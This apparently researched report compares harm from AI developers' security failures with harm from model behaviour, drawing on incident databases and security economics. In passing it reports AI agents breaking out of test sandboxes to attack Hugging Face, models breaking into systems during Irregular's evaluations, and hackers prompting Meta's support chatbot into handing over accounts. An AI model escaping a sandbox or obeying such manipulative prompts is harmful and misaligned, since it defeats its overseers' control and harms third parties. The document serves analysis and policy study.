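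Google's support is a reason to look closely at who benefits from the recommendations. Some, such as non-compete clauses and a ban on recording outputs in a way that could help train a rival model, protect developers' commercial interests. Evaluators need to keep outputs as evidence for their findings, so a broadly worded ban could hinder their work. But the report's main conclusion, that outside testing shouldn't face blanket restrictions, doesn't obviously favour developers.

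Hurel and colleagues warn that developers' fears about security are already limiting what evaluators can examine. A developer that shuts evaluators out may protect its secrets but miss a dangerous ability before release. Shutting them out might not even prevent the kind of theft that METR suffered in March, since the stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. Withholding unreleased models from METR in response would have weakened its tests without fixing the problem. A spending limit on the key would have been much less disruptive and could have stopped the thief within days.

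## Which has done more harm so far, security failures or model behaviour?

The most serious harm that anyone has blamed on an AI developer's product is death, in lawsuits over model behaviour and users' suicides. The largest theft, $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, came from security failures, but Binance uses AI and is not a leading developer of it. Thousands of smaller incidents are harder to compare because the people who collect AI incidents look for different things from those who collect security breaches.

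### What each dataset counts

The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm involving AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the work behind it in late 2018, when companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. The database's editors leave out harm that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a transfer to a fraudster. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

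Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, apply this test to a case much like several of the breaches at AI developers. A company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of conventional access controls, not because of any AI component. They place this case outside the database's scope. DeepSeek's open database and 302.ai's open storage would probably fail the test too, since a company that doesn't work on AI could have made the same mistake. The editors also usually exclude security flaws that researchers demonstrated but nobody exploited. They likewise usually exclude model errors that occur only during testing.

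Some security failures qualify for the database, such as a hacker persuading a support chatbot to transfer control of an account, but it mostly misses break-ins that didn't involve a model.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also relies on curators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort AI-related news events into three groups: incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and unrelated events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to end up under a separate entry, so the monitor may count a long-running story more than once.

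The OECD monitor's entry on the break-ins during tests at Irregular, the company that evaluated models for Anthropic, is titled *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major AI Models*. It attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment, which is a security failure, but lists them as an AI incident because models carried them out. The entry's automated explanation refers to harm to security and property, yet the entry labels the type of harm "human or fundamental rights".

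MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to re-sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, so it has the same gaps as the database. Its largest category is malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents happened before a system's release. MIT also rates the severity of each incident across ten kinds of harm, which is useful because a simple count gives a death and an embarrassing reply the same weight.

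The annual breach study by Verizon, the telecoms company, covers organisations in general, and its headline figures don't separate out AI developers. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the latest study, which uses data from 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, and 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Leaked keys seem to play a larger part in the known breaches at AI companies, but that may be because researchers who study AI companies look for leaked keys.

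| Dataset | What it counts | Would it include an AI company's open database? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Not unless an AI system helped cause the exposure |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Possibly, as a controversy |
| OECD monitor | News events in which AI led to harm or plausibly could | Possibly, if the language models link AI to the harm |
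| MIT's tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports, sorted by risk and severity | Not unless the AI Incident Database does |
| Verizon's annual study | Breaches at organisations of many kinds | Possibly, but not under a heading for AI developers |

### What 9,001 incidents reveal about security

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) combined the first three collections in the table and merged duplicate records, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds (6,129) came from the OECD's monitor, so the total depends heavily on what news outlets cover.

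A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and its cited articles. It assigned each incident one of 24 risk types and had to quote a passage in support. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and a person checked 100.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

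A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Agreement was high, at 0.92 between Opus 5.5 and the person across all labels, and between 0.88 and 0.90 for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on risk type. However, the two models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, and a sample of 100 contains few examples of any rare risk type. The checks therefore support the broad pattern more strongly than the count for a small category such as security.

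Overall, malicious use made up 43% of incidents and failures of AI systems' safety or reliability made up 13%. The paper gives no separate totals for security or privacy, but security incidents can be roughly estimated for a subset of 1,901 incidents that the team studied more closely. In that subset, 796 incidents were "system failures", which combine attacks on AI systems, false information and unreliable performance. False information accounts for roughly 170 of them, and unreliable performance for at most about 570, the total for the wider safety category it belongs to. That leaves around 60 attacks on AI systems, or 3% of the subset, and perhaps somewhat more. The paper groups privacy with four other risk types, and the five together had about 690 incidents, which is only an upper limit for privacy.

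The study's totals would not measure operational security even if they were exact. Its security category covers attacks on an AI system itself, such as stealing a model or tricking it with hidden instructions. Its privacy category includes both leaks and companies' own use of personal data, such as Meta's advertising systems profiling users under 18. The team's instructions for screening the OECD's reports excluded ordinary malware and "generic IT failures" unless AI was part of how they worked. This suited a study of harm from AI, but it removed many of the incidents that critics of AI developers' security are concerned about. The low share for security is therefore not evidence that ordinary security failures are rare or harmless.

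The study's main purpose was to compare incidents with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The 1,901 incidents are those for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Companies reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings.

That figure does not measure secrecy. Companies have to tell the SEC about risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, and one bad chatbot reply rarely matters to an investor in Google's parent company, Alphabet. A company may also announce an incident on its own website, which the study did not count. OpenAI and Anthropic did so after their models' break-ins in July, but the study excluded both from this comparison because neither files with the SEC. OpenAI appears in more of the 9,001 incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

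### Which harms go unreported?

Developers are well placed to know when their products hurt people, but they have a reason not to record it. People who sue over a product have to show harm, and the company's own records can become evidence. McGregor expects developers to become more reluctant to keep such records. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

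Security incidents are politically easier to collect because governments already coordinate reports of software flaws, and companies generally accept that sharing them helps everyone. McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and add other harms later. If they do, official data will contain more security failures than behaviour failures for some years, simply because governments asked about security first.

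Much security reporting stays out of public view, though. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site where companies can confidentially report attacks, such as tampering with a model, to MITRE, a US non-profit. Confidentiality encourages companies to report, but it keeps their reports out of public counts. Alleged deaths are more visible because a family that blames a chatbot can sue, which puts the case in the news.

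Allmendinger and colleagues add that incident databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries because the databases rely on the media. The size of these biases is unknown, so nobody can correct the totals for them.

### Deaths, fraud, leaked data and money

The harms from security failures and model behaviour have no common unit. Counting them would give a leaked email address the same weight as a death, and converting them to dollars would make the result depend on the value assigned to a life.

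Model behaviour appears to have caused more deaths and injuries than security failures. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, reached a settlement over a teenager's suicide, and McGregor notes a growing number of product liability lawsuits against OpenAI. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, but the allegation is that the product itself harmed its user, without a security breach. Public accounts of breaches at AI developers contain nothing comparable.

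Some documented psychological harm is much milder. In November 2024, a student asked Google's Gemini about the challenges facing ageing adults and received a reply telling the student to "please die". The student told reporters that the fear lasted more than a day.

The databases also contain physical accidents that have little to do with chatbots. A Tesla on Autopilot crashed into five police officers. In 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The study could not identify the robot's maker. Such accidents are further evidence that AI behaviour does serious harm, but the evaluations that OpenAI or Anthropic run on language models would not have prevented them.

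Fraud and abuse using AI outputs make up the largest group of incidents, and they are hard to classify as either security failures or model behaviour. When a criminal makes a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, the software does what its user asked and nobody breaks into the developer's servers. Developers test whether their models refuse such requests, so it is reasonable to count some of this harm as a failure of model behaviour. It is impossible to tell how much, because no organisation that provided or used the AI is named for 1,706 of the study's 3,828 incidents of malicious use.

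A security failure can also lead to misuse. Sidorkin's *AI Platforms Security* reports that after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, 4chan users boasted of making extremist chatbots with it. Meta released the next version openly a few months later, so the leak probably hastened such misuse more than it enabled it.

Security failures have affected far more people than model behaviour has, through leaked data. The open storage behind the Chat & Ask AI app alone held messages from more than 25 million users. It is unknown whether most of these exposures led to harm. In a better-documented case from March 2023, a bug in a software library led ChatGPT to show some users other people's details. The bug exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and last four card digits of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Italy's data protection authority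 cited the leak when it temporarily banned ChatGPT.

Sidorkin reviewed this and other leaks at major AI companies and found no substantial financial losses or extensive identity theft. The review predates the breaches of 2026, but published losses at AI developers, suppliers and evaluators are still small. METR's stolen model credits, worth about $600,000, are among the few losses with a dollar figure. Accounts of breach responses, such as LiteLLM's, usually describe the work but not its cost. Model failures also cost money to fix. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

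Meta paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over its face recognition, one of the largest payments connected with AI and privacy. The complaint concerned Meta's decision to use people's faces, so neither better security nor a better-behaved model would have helped.

### The Binance theft

The money stolen from Binance was more than 10,000 times METR's loss. Any comparison of financial harm therefore depends more on how the Binance theft is classified than on how all the other incidents combined are classified.

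*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June 2026, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

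In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company put him through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. They then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an AI tool that Binance had built or adopted for internal use to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, before moving on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

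By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds, but not the remaining $3.5 billion or so. Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. If Binance keeps its promise, its customers will have lost access to their money only temporarily. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

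News outlets disagreed about what to blame for the hack. Constantin's headline attributed it to a fake job interview, while Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed staff who let AI write their code. A monitor that classifies news articles could label the hack differently depending on which account it processed.

Under the AI Incident Database's test, the theft counts only if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI tool. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer when they started using the tool. It is unclear whether they could have reached the wallet developers without the tool, or whether the tool did anything that a better-behaved model would have refused. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the tool was new and that the other steps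 needed no AI.

The evidence so far suggests the theft was a security failure. The attackers relied on malware, impersonation and stolen credentials, and the AI tool was involved in one stage of a five-month campaign. The theft is a warning to companies that give internal AI tools wide access. But we can learn little from it about how well AI developers protect their own systems, so the losses shouldn't be added to those from breaches at AI developers.

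### Ten incidents under three rules

The classification depends on the rule in other cases besides Binance. The table below applies three rules to ten incidents. One classifies an incident by the first known mistake, another by whoever directly caused the harm, and the last by the cheapest control that would have prevented all or most of the harm. "Security" means a failure to protect systems or data, and "behaviour" means something a model did or produced.

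| Incident | First mistake | Immediate actor | Cheapest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT showing users' details, March 2023 | Security: a bug in a software library | Neither: ordinary software showed the data | Security: stricter separation of users' data |
| Gemini's message to a student, November 2024 | Behaviour: an abusive reply | Behaviour: the model | Behaviour: better training or filtering |
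| Character.AI and a teenager's suicide, as alleged | Behaviour: the chatbot's replies | Behaviour: the model | Behaviour: safer replies to vulnerable users |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Security: OpenAI shared more personal data than it needed to | Security: an attacker | Security: sharing less data |
| METR's stolen key, March 2026 | Behaviour: a model wrote an app with a faulty login | Security: a thief | Security: a review before the app went online |
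| Meta's support assistant, April 2026 | Security: the chatbot could reassign accounts without a reliable identity check | Behaviour: the chatbot handed over the accounts | Security: confirmation from the existing owner |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security: the sandboxes had an indirect route to the internet | Behaviour: the agents | Security: removing that route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name, 2026 | Security: an open internet connection | Behaviour: the model | Security: checking the connection before the test |
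| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Security: an exposed key | Security: an attacker | Security: revoking the key |
| Binance, October 2026 | Security: an engineer downloaded a tampered tool | Security: thieves | Security: an automatic pause on unusual withdrawals |

Hackers used simple text prompts to get Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. They took over accounts belonging to ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the Obama White House, and offered some for sale. Allmendinger and colleagues count this as an attack on an AI system.

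The ranking depends on how incidents are classified. Security failures outnumber model behaviour failures by seven to three when classified by the first mistake, and by eight to two when classified by the cheapest control. When incidents are classified by the immediate actor, model behaviour leads by five to four, and the ChatGPT bug fits neither category.

That reversal depends on debatable classifications. One could reasonably count the hackers, rather than Meta's chatbot, as the immediate actors, which would put security ahead by five to four. METR's first mistake could likewise be the researcher's decision to put an untested app online rather than the model's faulty code. The ten incidents are also a selection of well-documented cases, so the scores show how much the rules matter, not how common each kind of failure is. A different selection might have included several deepfake scams,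 which belong on neither side.

Looking for the cheapest control will usually point to a security measure, because revoking a key or closing a connection costs far less than retraining a model. The rule helps a manager decide what to fix next, but it is a poor guide to who was at fault.

The most serious incidents in the table are classified the same way under all three rules. Binance is a security failure, and the alleged harm at Character.AI is a behaviour failure. So security failures have cost more money if the total includes companies that merely use AI. Among AI developers and their suppliers, the worst alleged harm to individuals comes from model behaviour, but security failures have exposed the private data of far more people.

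## Why might a developer spend too little on security?

When a company leaks its users' conversations, much of the harm falls on the users, who had no say in the company's security. Economists call a cost that a company's decision imposes on others an externality. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend less on security than it would if it had to pay for everyone's. It can therefore spend too little even if it judges its own losses correctly and runs no behaviour evaluations.

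### Who pays when security fails

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

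The countries' banks may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that liability affects how well a company spends its security budget as well as how large the budget is. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails.

The theft of METR's key fits the rule, because METR was in a position to protect the key but the developer paid for the thief's use of its models. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from sandboxes that Hugging Face did not control.

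Attackers can also use one victim's computer against another. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, observed that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers using them against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, compares connecting an insecure computer to the internet with burning coal, because other people bear some of the harm in both cases.

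A developer has good reason to protect its training methods, because it bears most of the loss if a competitor steals them. It has less reason to stop criminals from stealing model weights and using them for hacking, since much of the damage would fall on strangers.

### Buyers cannot easily judge security

Customers could reward secure companies by paying them more, but only if they could tell which ones were secure. Anderson explains the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. In it, sellers have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

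An inference provider that spends more to keep its promise not to store customers' prompts ("zero data retention") may not be able to charge more, because customers can't tell it from one that breaks the promise. The seller of a good used car has the same problem when buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

Outside certification could help, depending on who pays for it. Under an early American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it was going to use itself. Under the later international scheme, Common Criteria, the seller pays a commercial laboratory, so sellers can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he was involved in, though disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

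Anderson also explains why companies release software before it is secure. If each new user makes a product more valuable to other users, the company that gets ahead early may win the whole market. It can then be rational to release now and fix the security two versions later. Whether AI models have such strong network effects is debatable, since gateways like LiteLLM make it fairly easy to switch between them, but a developer may still expect early customers to stay.

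### Firms exposed to one another's weaknesses

A company's own security spending protects it less if threats can also reach it through other companies. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still receive a dangerous bag from an airline that doesn't.

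Their numerical example applies equally well to two companies with connected computers. A company that doesn't invest in security has a 20% chance of a loss that starts in its own systems, and a 10% chance of causing a loss at the other company. A loss costs 1,000 and protection costs 185. Protection removes only the risk that starts in a company's own systems. The table gives a company's expected cost.

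| | If the other company invests | If the other company does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| It invests | 185 | 285 |
| It does not invest | 200 | 280 |

If the other company invests, paying 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200 is worthwhile. If the other company doesn't, investing costs 185 and still leaves an expected loss of 100 through the other company, for a total of 285. Not investing leaves an expected loss of 280, which is 200 plus 80% of 100, because the model assumes that a second failure does no further damage.

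There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which neither company can do better by changing its decision alone. Both invest at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. In general, if *p* is the chance of a loss starting at home, *q* the chance of one arriving from the other company, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of protection, both outcomes are stable when

*pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*

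Here the limits are 180 and 200. Computer networks make the problem worse because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If none of the other *n* − 1 companies on a network invests, protection is worthwhile only if it costs less than *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). That limit falls from 180 with two companies to about 77 with ten and about 1 with 50.

AI companies share this kind of exposure when they install the same software, as LiteLLM's users did. But the model understates what each company can do alone. A company can limit the damage from a supplier's mistake by delaying updates or keeping fewer keys on each machine.

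When both outcomes are stable, a small incentive can be enough to get companies to invest. In the two-company example, a fine of just over 5 for failing to invest would make protection the better choice whatever the other company did. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require its members to take precautions and let them refuse to deal with companies that don't. Making each company pay for the losses it passes on would work in theory, but finding out where a loss started can be slow and expensive, for example when a criminal waits months before using a stolen key.

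### How much would a company spend to protect itself?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much extra a company should spend on security to minimise its own expected costs. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's existing protection, *L* the loss if it does, and *z* the extra spending. The example here assumes that an attack is certain; otherwise *L* has to be multiplied by the chance of an attack.

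Spending reduces the chance of a breach, but each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. One formula with this property is

chance of a breach = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

where *α* and *β* measure how much protection the money buys. The company's total expected cost is its spending plus its remaining expected loss:

*z* + *vL* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

The total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Differentiating gives

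*αβvL* / (*αz* + 1)^(*β* + 1) = 1

and solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

*z** = [(*αβvL*)^(1/(*β* + 1)) − 1] / *α*

If *αβvL* is 1 or less, the best extra spending is zero.

As an invented example, suppose that *v* is 0.4, *α* is 0.000001 per dollar, *β* is 1 and a breach would cost the company $50 million. Without extra spending, the company expects to lose $20 million. Since *αβvL* is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, the company should spend about $3.5 million.

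We can check this by adding $1 million at a time, a method that *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends to managers. The first million halves the chance of a breach to 20% and saves $10 million in expected losses. The second saves $3.3 million and the third $1.7 million. The fourth saves exactly $1 million, so spending all of it leaves the company no better off than stopping at $3 million.

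Now suppose the same breach would also cost other people $450 million, for a total loss of $500 million. If the company had to pay for all of it, the best amount for it to spend on security would rise to about $13.1 million.

| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $3.5 million | $13.1 million |
| Chance of a breach | 8.9% | 2.8% |
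| Company's spending plus its own expected loss | $7.9 million | $14.6 million |
| Expected loss to other people | $40.2 million | $12.7 million |
| Total expected cost | $48.2 million | $27.3 million |

Spending the larger amount would save society as a whole about $21 million but leave the company $6.6 million worse off. A well-run company that answers only to its shareholders would therefore choose the smaller amount.

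A fine can narrow the gap by adding to the company's own loss. If the company were certain to pay $100 million after any breach, its best spending would rise to about $6.7 million. Spending would reach $13.1 million only if fines and compensation covered the whole $450 million. If regulators discovered only half of all breaches, the fines would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

### The 37% limit and its exceptions

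Gordon and Loeb are best known for finding a limit on sensible spending. For the formula above and one other, a company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without extra protection. For the formula above, the highest possible share is

(*β* / (*β* + 1))^(*β* + 1)

This equals 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 1/*e* as *β* grows. The company in the example spends about 17% of its expected loss.

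The limit is a ceiling rather than a target, and the best amount is often far below it. It also depends on which losses the calculation includes. In the example, 37% of the company's own expected loss is $7.4 million, well short of the $13.1 million that would be best for everyone, so a company could follow the rule and still spend much too little.

Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *v*^(*αz* + 1), a company may do best to spend nothing on protecting information that is already very likely to leak, because it would have to close so many routes. With a potential loss of $400,000 and *α* of 0.00001, extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Something similar may apply to research ideas that hundreds of a developer's employees already know.

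Mathematicians later extended the 37% limit to many other formulas, but it doesn't always hold. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) describes a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When one technical condition is relaxed, that amount approaches 100%.

Willemson's cases involve threats that a company can remove almost completely by spending enough. Suppose a $19 million project would remove an expected loss of $20 million, and spending half as much would remove half the loss. Each dollar spent then prevents slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, so the company should pay for the whole project, which costs 95% of the expected loss.

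The limit also fails to hold when security has large fixed costs, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. They assumed that a company could spend a little more and get a little more protection. That is reasonable for a team that searches for exposed keys, but not for an isolated data centre, which gives no protection until it is complete.

The original model also treats attacks as a fixed hazard. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the defender's best level of spending may be as high as the whole potential loss. By contrast, *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) covers several periods instead of one and finds that a change in technology could reduce the best level of spending.

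Gordon and Loeb deliberately left out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, which is the most important restriction for model weights. They assumed a company that cares only about average results, and they considered this unrealistic when a loss could be immense. A more cautious company would spend more. The 37% limit is therefore not an argument against expensive protection from hostile states.

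### What happens when one task is easier to measure

Crowding out needs a different explanation from neglect, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides one. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied how to reward people who have several tasks when some are hard to measure. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

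AI developers may be in a similar position, since outsiders can compare evaluation results but can't see how well a company protects its servers. Suppose a developer puts effort *e*1 into evaluations and *e*2 into security. Customers, investors and regulators reward each unit of effort by *b*1 and *b*2. A simple version of the model gives the cost of the effort as

(*e*1² + *e*2²)/2 + *k* · *e*1 · *e*2

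where *k* is between −1 and 1. If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other more expensive, perhaps because both need the same few engineers. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. For example, better records of what agents do could help both testers and security staff.

The developer adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the extra cost:

*b*1 = *e*1 + *k* · *e*2

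*b*2 = *e*2 + *k* · *e*1

Solving the two equations for security effort gives

*e*2 = (*b*2 − *k* · *b*1) / (1 − *k*²)

In the table, the reward for security stays at 1 and the reward for evaluations rises from 1 to 1.5. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| *k* | Reward for evaluations | Effort on evaluations | Effort on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
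| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When *k* is 0.5, the larger reward for evaluations halves the effort on security. When *k* is −0.5, it increases that effort from 2 to 2.33. If the reward rose to 2 with *k* at 0.5, the developer would stop working on security. Whether evaluations crowd out security therefore depends on whether *k* is positive, which only evidence about developers' staff, money and attention can establish.

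One remedy for crowding out is to reward the measured task less. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can easily measure delay but not how carefully the builder works, so a builder offered such a bonus would rush. In some versions of their model, the best reward for the measured task is zero. Giving no reward for AI evaluations would be a poor policy if it led developers to miss dangerous abilities.

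It may be better to reward security more. With *k* at 0.5 and the reward for evaluations at 1.5, raising the reward for security from 1 to 1.25 brings security effort back to 0.67. Outsiders would first need some way to observe security, but the cash-machine example suggests that liability can partly substitute for observation. A bank that has to repay stolen money has a reason to prevent fraud even if customers never inspect its systems.

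Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a company should assign easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer with a separate security team should therefore see less crowding out than one whose engineers do both security and behaviour testing. But separate teams may still compete for the same budget, in which case their managers would face the trade-off instead of the engineers.

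### Do customers punish companies for breaches?

All these models depend on what a breach costs the company. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches are supposed to raise that cost, mainly because customers who learn of a breach can leave. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers do leave.

Hydari and colleagues studied Home Depot, the largest American home improvement retailer. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the company over several months. The company apparently noticed only when a journalist reported the theft that September. The breach affected every store, so the researchers could not compare affected stores with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only if there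 was a Lowe's nearby.

The data covered debit card purchases at these 302 stores over 20 weeks, about half of them before the disclosure. Sales at stores near a Lowe's did not fall detectably compared with sales at the others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of more than 10%. The estimate for customer visits was more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally.

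Hydari and colleagues describe an earlier study that did find an effect. After a breach at a retailer with several sales channels, customers of the affected channel spent less there, and some moved to the retailer's other channels. The effect faded over time.

An AI company's customers may not behave like shoppers, because many of them are businesses that can cancel contracts. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after Mixpanel was breached, Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenRouter removed three inference providers. Suppliers to AI companies may therefore have more to lose from a breach than Home Depot did. These examples don't show that customers would leave a leading developer, which is harder to replace than an analytics company.

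Some companies may also neglect security against their own interests. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a paper on hiring after breaches, cites earlier research showing that security spending costs less and works better before a breach than after one. Yet it reports that companies mostly invest afterwards or invest too little. Externalities alone can't explain this, because a company that expects to buy the protection anyway would save money by buying it sooner.

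### Do disclosure laws improve security?

Disclosure laws are meant to address costs such as those of identity theft. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) cites an estimate that identity theft cost American consumers an average of $1,300 per incident and more than $15 billion in total in 2014. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their data. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet.

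*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the laws' effect using reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An early draft found an average reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published version found a 6.1% reduction in identity theft caused by breaches. Even a very effective law could not have eliminated most identity theft, because company breaches caused at most 35% of the cases with a known origin.

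Studies that directly count breaches disagree on whether notification laws reduce them. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* covers the laws passed from 2003 to 2018 and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also makes use of the laws' different dates, but finds a significant reduction, especially among companies that rely heavily on sensitive customer data.

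Both results should be treated with caution, partly because a disclosure law changes which breaches researchers can see. If companies have to announce breaches they used to hide, the count can rise even while security improves. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* summarises a further objection from Kesari, that researchers usually treat the laws as if they all did the same thing. Some laws also require companies to notify regulators, some let individuals sue, and they set different thresholds for when a breach counts as harmful.

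Studies of how companies responded to the laws avoid the problem of hidden breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* finds that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies became more likely to increase investment in cybersecurity, and that shareholders saw them as less risky. But companies can also prepare for a breach without making one less likely. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that they held more cash after the laws passed.

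Disclosure laws probably lead some companies to take security more seriously, but the evidence that they reduce breaches is mixed. The laws also concern personal data, so they give a developer little reason to protect its model weights or research. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 breach of its staff forum, partly because the hacker had taken no customer data.

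## What do safety frameworks and laws require on security?

Breach-notification laws cover personal data, so a developer's duty to protect its model weights comes mainly from safety frameworks and newer AI laws. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Most frameworks and laws require both behaviour evaluations and security. Developers usually have to publish their evaluation results but mostly just describe their security measures.

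### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

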